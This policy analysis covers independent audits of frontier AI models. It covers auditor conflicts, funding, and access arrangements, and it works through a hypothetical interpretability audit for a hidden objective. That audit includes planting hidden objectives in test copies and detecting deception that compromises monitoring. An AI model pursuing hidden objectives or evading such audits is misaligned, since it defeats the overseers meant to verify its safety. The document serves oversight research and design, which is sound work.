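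These laws have not eliminated bad audits. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 when €1.9 billion in supposed cash turned out not to exist. EY (formerly Ernst & Young) had approved its accounts for about a decade. PCAOB inspectors concluded that auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023. Inspectors tend to select riskier audits, so the overall rate is probably lower.

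Bodies that oversee auditors can have conflicts of interest too. KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits it planned to inspect, so that KPMG staff could revise the files beforehand. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over this and over cheating on internal training exams. An overseer of AI auditors would need its own cooling-off rules and would have to keep its inspection plans secret from the firms it inspects.

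AI companies could easily copy now the rule from financial auditing that a board committee, rather than management, hires and dismisses the auditor. OpenAI already has a safety committee that could do this, and all signatories to the White House Accord are expected to have an independent board committee. Directors can still be too friendly to management, but they are one step further from the team being audited. The Accord's deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before its deadline for board review, so managers will probably choose the first auditors.

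### Remedies for AI auditing

| Remedy | What it improves | What it leaves in place | Who could start it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Readers can allow for the conflict | The conflict itself | Any auditor, now |
| AEF-1 | Auditors disclose the same things and can't take payment that depends on results | Hope of future access and jobs | Auditors and companies, now |
| Accreditation | Auditors must show competence and have a credential to lose | The company chooses and pays | The profession, then governments |
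| Pooled or public funding | The auditor's income doesn't come directly from the client | The company may still choose the auditor and control access | Companies by agreement, or lawmakers |
| Assignment by a third party | The company can't shop for a lenient auditor | Some dependence on the company's cooperation | Trustees or a regulator |

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company, and bans payment that depends on the findings. Brundage and colleagues use it to check whether a report states who did the evaluation, what it covered, and how the company limited access and publication.

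After Bak-Coleman's first article, people involved in the Forum pointed him to AEF-1 as an answer to his concerns. Bak-Coleman (2026) replied in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard has large gaps. Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. It requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but doesn't expressly forbid control by one. It is lenient about family, friends and colleagues, and it doesn't require donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies.

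Most of these gaps would be easy to close. The standard could cover jobs and consulting from the past two years, ban job negotiations during an audit and for six months afterwards, and require evaluators to name large donors with stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman's other objection, that the prospect of future access can influence a current evaluation, is harder to answer because no form can remove an evaluator's wish to be invited back. A fixed-term contract or a legal right of access would help more.

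Accreditation would mainly address competence. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with extra certificates for specialities such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do technical work under supervision. But accreditation alone won't make auditors honest. The auditors in Gujarat were certified and still reported false readings when the factories paid them.

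Funding is the most promising area for companies to go beyond disclosure. Brundage and colleagues, many of whom work for organisations that would carry out the audits, list several possible sources, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers in high-risk industries, and a levy on AI companies. They don't recommend one because there is little evidence on how well each works, but in January 2026 they called for progress by the end of the year.

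Insurers have an advantage over the other sources because they lose money if an auditor underestimates a risk. But they only have a stake in losses that the policy covers. An insurer that will pay at most $500 million has little financial reason to distinguish a $1 billion disaster from a much larger one. Some insurers are also trying to exclude AI risks altogether.

A levy has good precedents. American nuclear plants have resident government inspectors, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. A plant can't choose its inspector or withhold the inspector's salary after a bad report. Listed companies likewise fund most of the budget of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) through a compulsory fee.

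Audits are inexpensive by the industry's standards. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a more thorough one $1 million or more, while continuous audits with the deepest access could cost several million dollars a year. Auditing all six companies in the White House Accord at $5 million each would cost $30 million a year, whereas Anthropic's planned investment with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year. Some of that investment will go on training and tools, but its size suggests that the companies could afford a common fund without waiting for a law.

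If auditors are paid from a central fund, someone other than the audited company needs to choose them. An auditor chosen by the company would still have a reason to please it, even if the fund paid the bill. For much the same reason, American lawmakers considered having a public board assign credit rating agencies to certain investments after the 2008 financial crisis. Congress ordered a study, but regulators never adopted the system. AI companies may resist a similar system. They could, however, agree to it by contract and keep the right to object to an auditor for stated security reasons.

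### Too few auditors for strict rules

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people, including government staff, worked full time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 employees and Apollo about 15 to 20. Interpretability is only one part of this work, so the number who could lead a weight-level audit must be smaller. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for each role on the development team, which would make the shortage worse.

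Some rules from financial auditing would exclude nearly every candidate if applied to AI. Financial regulators often see a risk to independence when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor that worked only for the six Accord companies and earned the same from each would get about 17% of its income from each client. It would need at least seven equal clients to stay below 15%, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire it. Accenture would meet the limit easily, because even all of Anthropic's $200 million a year would be only about 0.3% of its roughly $70 billion in annual revenue.

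A limit on fees favours large firms, which are likely to have other business with AI companies, while a ban on other business favours small specialists, which are likely to depend on a few clients. Imposing both could leave no eligible auditor with the necessary skills. The ban matters more for now, because a common fund could end the specialists' dependence on a few clients but wouldn't stop a large firm from protecting its other business with AI companies.

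Cooling-off periods also rule out many of the best candidates, who have recently worked for an AI company. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting such people join an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task. For example, a researcher who left OpenAI six months ago might help connect the auditor's software to OpenAI's systems but wouldn't judge the results. Rotation should apply to lead auditors before it applies to whole auditing organisations, because a new organisation has to learn the AI company's systems and rebuild many of its tools for each model.

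Assigning auditors by lottery would be premature while the pool of eligible auditors is small. Suppose five organisations could do a certain interpretability audit, but the developer's rival has invested in one, another sells software to the developer and a third is busy. Independent trustees could choose between the remaining two on skill and availability. As the pool grows, perhaps by training academic researchers as Brundage and colleagues propose, the trustees could start choosing at random.

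Repeat checks need far fewer people. A fund could pay a second team to rerun two or three of an auditor's most important measurements on the saved model, choosing which measurements to rerun only after the auditor submits its report. Two specialists might finish in a week if the company has kept the model, the auditor's code and the records of the original test. The auditor wouldn't know in advance which results would be checked, so it would have a reason to get all of them right.

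## A complete access arrangement worked through

Decisions about access, vetting, premises, publication and payment affect one another, so it helps to plan one audit from start to finish. The audit below is hypothetical, and its dates and costs are estimates, with notes on which are based on real cases.

### The hypothetical audit

A company has finished training a model with a trillion weights and plans to release it. Five interpretability researchers have twelve weeks to test whether it pursues a hidden objective, such as steering users towards its developer's products while claiming to be neutral. Twelve weeks is 60 working days, three times the 20 that the EU's Code of Practice treats as enough for most model evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues.

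The team needs full control of the prompt, access to activations and gradients, the ability to steer the model, and a supervised search of the training data. Before starting, it writes down what would count as evidence of a hidden objective. Brundage and colleagues recommend this because it stops auditors from fitting the test to the results.

As a control, a second outside group, working under the same security rules, trains hidden objectives into two test copies of the model. The audit team examines these copies and the original without knowing which is which. If it misses the planted objectives, finding nothing in the original means very little. If it finds them, a clean result on the original is still only mildly reassuring, because an objective that arose naturally may be harder to detect.

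### Computing needs

We assume that each weight takes up one byte and that each server has eight NVIDIA H200 processors with 141 GB of memory per processor.

| Task | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load one copy of the model | 1 trillion × 1 byte ÷ 141 GB | 8 processors, or 16 with room to work |
| Record activations for 3 billion tokens | 3 billion ÷ 14,000 tokens a second | 60 hours |
| Store them for one layer | 3 billion × 16,384 × 2 bytes | 98 TB |
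| Train a sparse autoencoder with a million features | 6 × 33 billion weights × 3 billion tokens ÷ (16 processors × 4 × 10^14 operations a second) | 26 hours |
| Run three probes on 10,000 transcripts | 10,000 ÷ 84 a minute | 2 hours |
| Fine-tune every weight | 1 trillion × 16 bytes ÷ 141 GB | 114 processors |

The recording speed comes from Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*. Working with Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters, Goodfire reached 14,000 tokens a second on eight processors, and its activations for one layer filled only 33 TB after compression. The probe speed comes from *vLLM-Lens*, which introduces an open tool from the UK government. The tool ran three lie-detection probes on 371 transcripts in under five minutes, with another trillion-parameter model on 16 older processors. It works only with the running total that each layer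 reads and adds to, so a team studying other parts of the model would have to extend it. The figures for training and fine-tuning are standard rules of thumb.

With 32 processors, the team can run two copies of the model, one for experiments and one for recording activations. It can't fine-tune every weight, so it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. Renting 32 processors for 2,016 hours costs about $284,000 at a typical price of $4.40 per processor-hour.

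The team also has to choose its layers carefully because its storage is limited. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data to build a full set of interpretability tools for its Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. That is about 1,100 times the storage in the table, for much smaller models.

### Under a company agreement

The company's chief executive has promised outside evaluators access, and the company signs a contract like OpenAI's with Transluce, but with access to the model weights added. Only the promise obliges it to sign. The company approves each auditor, agrees on the scope with the audit team and decides whether to grant requests for more access.

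The team works in the company's offices on the company's machines. It can take out notes, scores, graphs and short transcripts once a company employee has checked them. If the company wants to redact a passage and the team objects, the dispute goes to executives and then to the board's safety committee. The company pays for the processors, and a foundation pays the auditors.

Six weeks is a reasonable estimate for the negotiations, given how long the 2026 agreements took to set up.

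### Under an independent review panel

Here the company has already signed a three-year contract to carry out any operation that an independent review panel approves. The contract covers every model above a certain size, including internal ones, so approved auditors can apply as soon as training ends. The panel has vetted the five auditors in advance and rules on the scope within two weeks. The company can object on security grounds, but has to propose an alternative.

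The team works in a secure research environment on the company's premises. It can export up to 100 MB of files a day, and a checker employed by the panel releases them. An arbiter named in the contract settles redaction disputes within a week. The company pays a fixed annual sum into a fund, and the panel pays the auditors from it.

This timetable depends on negotiating the contract and vetting auditors beforehand, which could take months. Even an established panel can be slow if it has to start from nothing, as some requests for clinical trial data showed.

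### Under a regulator's order

The European Commission decides that it can't tell from the company's documents whether the model is safe, and orders an evaluation under Article 92 of the AI Act. It appoints the five auditors as its experts, sets the scope and has the company send the weights to a neutral host.

The company would have two serious objections. First, the Act mainly covers models that companies place on the EU market, so it may not cover an unreleased one. Second, Article 92 doesn't expressly allow the Commission to move weights to someone else's computers. The example assumes that both objections fail, though either could succeed.

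In *A Blueprint for a Secure EU AI Audit Ecosystem*, Alejandro Tlaie suggests possible hosts, including Europe's public supercomputers and the AI gigafactories, large computing centres that the EU is planning. So far Europe has tried something much smaller, a pilot described in *eDIF* (2025) in which researchers remotely studied the internals of models with up to 70 billion parameters. The service was stable, but activations were slow to download and some experiments were interrupted. Auditors should therefore analyse activations on the neutral host's computers, as an output limit would require anyway.

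The company would want to hide its weights from the host's staff, so the model would have to run in a trusted execution environment. OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026), the programme for a Brussels event on a proposed European pilot, puts the extra running time in ordinary use at 5–7% for a model with 744 billion parameters. When auditors record activations, the extra time rises to 33–38%, according to McCann-Sayles and Verma's *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (2026). They work for the company whose platform the researchers used, so they have little reason to exaggerate the slowdown.

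Most of the difference comes from how the software runs the model. Normally it records the sequence of operations once and replays it for each new token with a single instruction. The tool for reading activations can't work during a replay, so the software must send every instruction separately, and the protected hardware encrypts all this traffic. This mainly affects the model while it is generating text, so auditors can reduce the problem by recording activations on finished transcripts, which the model processes in large batches.

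To make up for a 38% slowdown, the team needs a third copy of the model. That takes 48 processors and costs about $426,000. But the published measurements come from a model that fits on one server, and each copy of this one fills two. Trask and colleagues describe protected computing across many servers as the next step for the technology. A host could fit the model on one server by compressing the weights to 4 bits, but then the team would be auditing a slightly different model, unless the company plans to release it in that form.

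Moving a terabyte of weights over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes less than 15 minutes. Legal work and code review take much longer, and Trask and colleagues found that these, rather than the hardware, were the main bottleneck.

Only results in formats agreed in advance can leave the host. The experts report to the Commission, which decides what to publish. The company can delay publication for years by challenging that decision in court, as PTC Therapeutics did.

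The Commission pays for the audit. The AI Office has offered €9 million for outside help with monitoring AI risks, split into six contracts, one of them on loss of control over AI (BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*). An equal split would give each contract €1.5 million. One audit like this would use most of that sum, which also has to cover risk modelling and new tests.

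### Time and money

| | Company agreement | Review panel | Regulator's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide on access | 6 weeks | 2 weeks | 16 weeks |
| Prepare machines and code | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Test the model | 12 weeks | 12 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Review the report and settle disputes | 3 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
| **Total time** | **23 weeks** | **20 weeks** | **40 weeks** |
| Auditors | $600,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
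| Processors | $284,000 | $284,000 | $426,000 |
| Checkers, panel or host staff | Company's own staff | $180,000 | $360,000 |
| **Total cost** | **$0.9 million** | **$1.1 million** | **$1.4 million** |

The auditors' cost assumes that each of the five spends 20 weeks on the project, including preparation and writing, at $6,000 a week. The panel needs 30 weeks of other people's time and the neutral host needs 60, both costed at the same rate. The 16 weeks for the regulator's decision match the 80 working days that EU law allows for platform data requests.

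None of the three would finish within three months of the end of training, and the company may want to release the model by then. The team could give a provisional opinion after its first 20 working days and publish the full report later.

### The three arrangements compared

The words in brackets show what each entry mainly rests on: evidence from AI audits, evidence from another field, or judgement.

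| | Company agreement | Review panel | Regulator's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | The company decides; only one of the five arrangements from 2026 clearly included model internals (AI evidence) | Everything in the plan, while the contract lasts (judgement) | Everything in the plan, if the order survives in court (judgement) |
| Theft risk | Low, because no copy leaves the company (judgement) | Lowest, because the room also has an output limit (judgement) | Highest, because a second site holds the weights (judgement) |
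| Protection of the company's know-how | Weakest, because auditors move around the offices (judgement) | Good, because auditors stay in one room (judgement) | Good, though outsiders must review some code (AI evidence) |
| Protection of the auditors' tests | Weak, because the company runs the machines (judgement) | Moderate, with encrypted logs (judgement) | Strong, because the company doesn't run the machines (judgement) |
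| Independence | Weak; OpenAI gave much less access than its chief executive had promised (AI evidence) | Stronger; pollution auditors reported more honestly when others assigned and paid them (other field) | Strong against the company, weaker against political pressure (judgement) |
| Speed | 23 weeks, based on how quickly the 2026 agreements began (AI evidence) | 20 weeks, if the contract already exists (judgement) | 40 weeks, based on platform law (other field) |
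| Cost | $0.9 million (judgement) | $1.1 million (judgement) | $1.4 million (judgement) |

For this audit, the review panel looks like the best choice because it creates no new copy of the weights outside the company and somebody other than the company rules on refusals. But nobody has run such a panel for model weights, and most of its entries rest on judgement. A company agreement makes more sense if no panel exists and the release is close. A regulator's order is worth the delay if the company refuses access or might tamper with the tests.

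### How much assurance the audit could give

If the team finds no hidden objective, the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 help show how much confidence the public should place in that result.

| Level | Typical length and access | What it could still miss | Ready, by their estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; text, reasoning, output probabilities, some documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already |
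| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some model internals, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, training data and relevant staff | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, inspections at short notice, tamper-evident records | Entirely new ways to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

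The dates for the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, assumed that large investments would begin soon. At AAL-3, somebody other than the audited company has to pay the auditors. AAL-4 is meant to be strong enough to verify compliance with an international treaty and would probably need government involvement.

The hypothetical team has AAL-3 model access, but only for twelve weeks and one model, so its conclusion would reach AAL-2 at best. The team could say that it found no hidden objective in this version of the model, but it could not rule one out in the company's other models. Auditors use the term "portfolio blindness" for the mistake of judging a whole company by its best-behaved model.

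The same audit could qualify for AL3, the highest level on the scale that Charnock and colleagues propose, if the company also disclosed enough information. The two scales are compatible because AL3 describes what the auditors can see, while an assurance level describes how far readers can rely on the result. But a company could advertise "level 3 access" and let customers assume level 3 assurance, so a report should state both levels in full.

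### Where the published proposals disagree

Proposals differ on when audits should become compulsory. Tlaie's blueprint starts with voluntary pilots and makes audits mandatory once the pilots have shown that they are feasible. Brundage and colleagues put more weight on incentives. They want governments to require audits of any AI they buy, and to settle quickly whether insurers can exclude AI risks. Starting with pilots is sensible for audits at a neutral host, since nobody has audited a trillion-parameter model at one. It is harder to justify for audits on company premises, which METR already carries out. Starting with pilots also gives companies a reason to let them fail, since success would make audits mandatory.

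They also differ on what audits are for. The blueprint presents an audit system as a way to improve the EU's competitiveness, digital sovereignty and defence. This may help win public funding, but an American company could reasonably ask whether a host with those aims should hold its weights. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence.

The sharpest technical disagreement is about protected hardware. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* calls it production-ready and offers three ways to set up an audit, each requiring the parties to trust different people. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, warns that the technology is very difficult to use securely. It says the field lacks mature software for checking a machine's hardware attestation and then releasing secrets to it, which a company would need before sending its weights.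 Both could be right, since the chips could be ready for production even if the software around them isn't. But a company can't recall a stolen copy of its model, so ANSSI's caution should count for more with frontier models.

Hurel and colleagues recommend that security concerns not delay evaluations that are critical for safety. That is easier to accept if the weights stay with the company. If a neutral host isn't secure enough, the audit can still take place on the company's premises.

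### Signs that an arrangement is failing

| Warning sign | What the auditors should do |
|---|---|
| The company declines requests without giving reasons, or doesn't answer them | Publish the number of refusals, and assume the missing evidence is unfavourable unless the company justifies withholding it, as financial auditors can |
| The model's fingerprint or output probabilities don't match those of the version the company plans to release | Stop, find out which model they have been testing, and repeat the affected tests |
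| The company keeps training the model during the audit | State which version the findings cover, and retest the new one before anyone relies on them |
| The company has a more capable internal model that the auditors can't examine | Say so in the report, and limit the conclusion to the model they tested |
| The computing power is too small for the method; at 100 tokens a second, for example, recording 3 billion tokens would take 347 days | Ask for more, or drop the method and say which question it leaves open |
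| The team fails to find the objectives planted in the test copies | Don't present a clean result on the real model as reassuring |
| Output checks take longer when the results look bad for the company | Record the time each check takes, and complain to the panel or regulator |
| A unique marker phrase hidden in the secret tests turns up in a later model's output | Assume the company trained on the tests, and replace them |
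| The auditors are negotiating their next contract while they write the report | Disclose it, and have somebody with no stake in the contract review the conclusions |
| The report can't say what the auditors were unable to see, or how that affects the conclusion | Withhold any overall assurance, and publish that decision |
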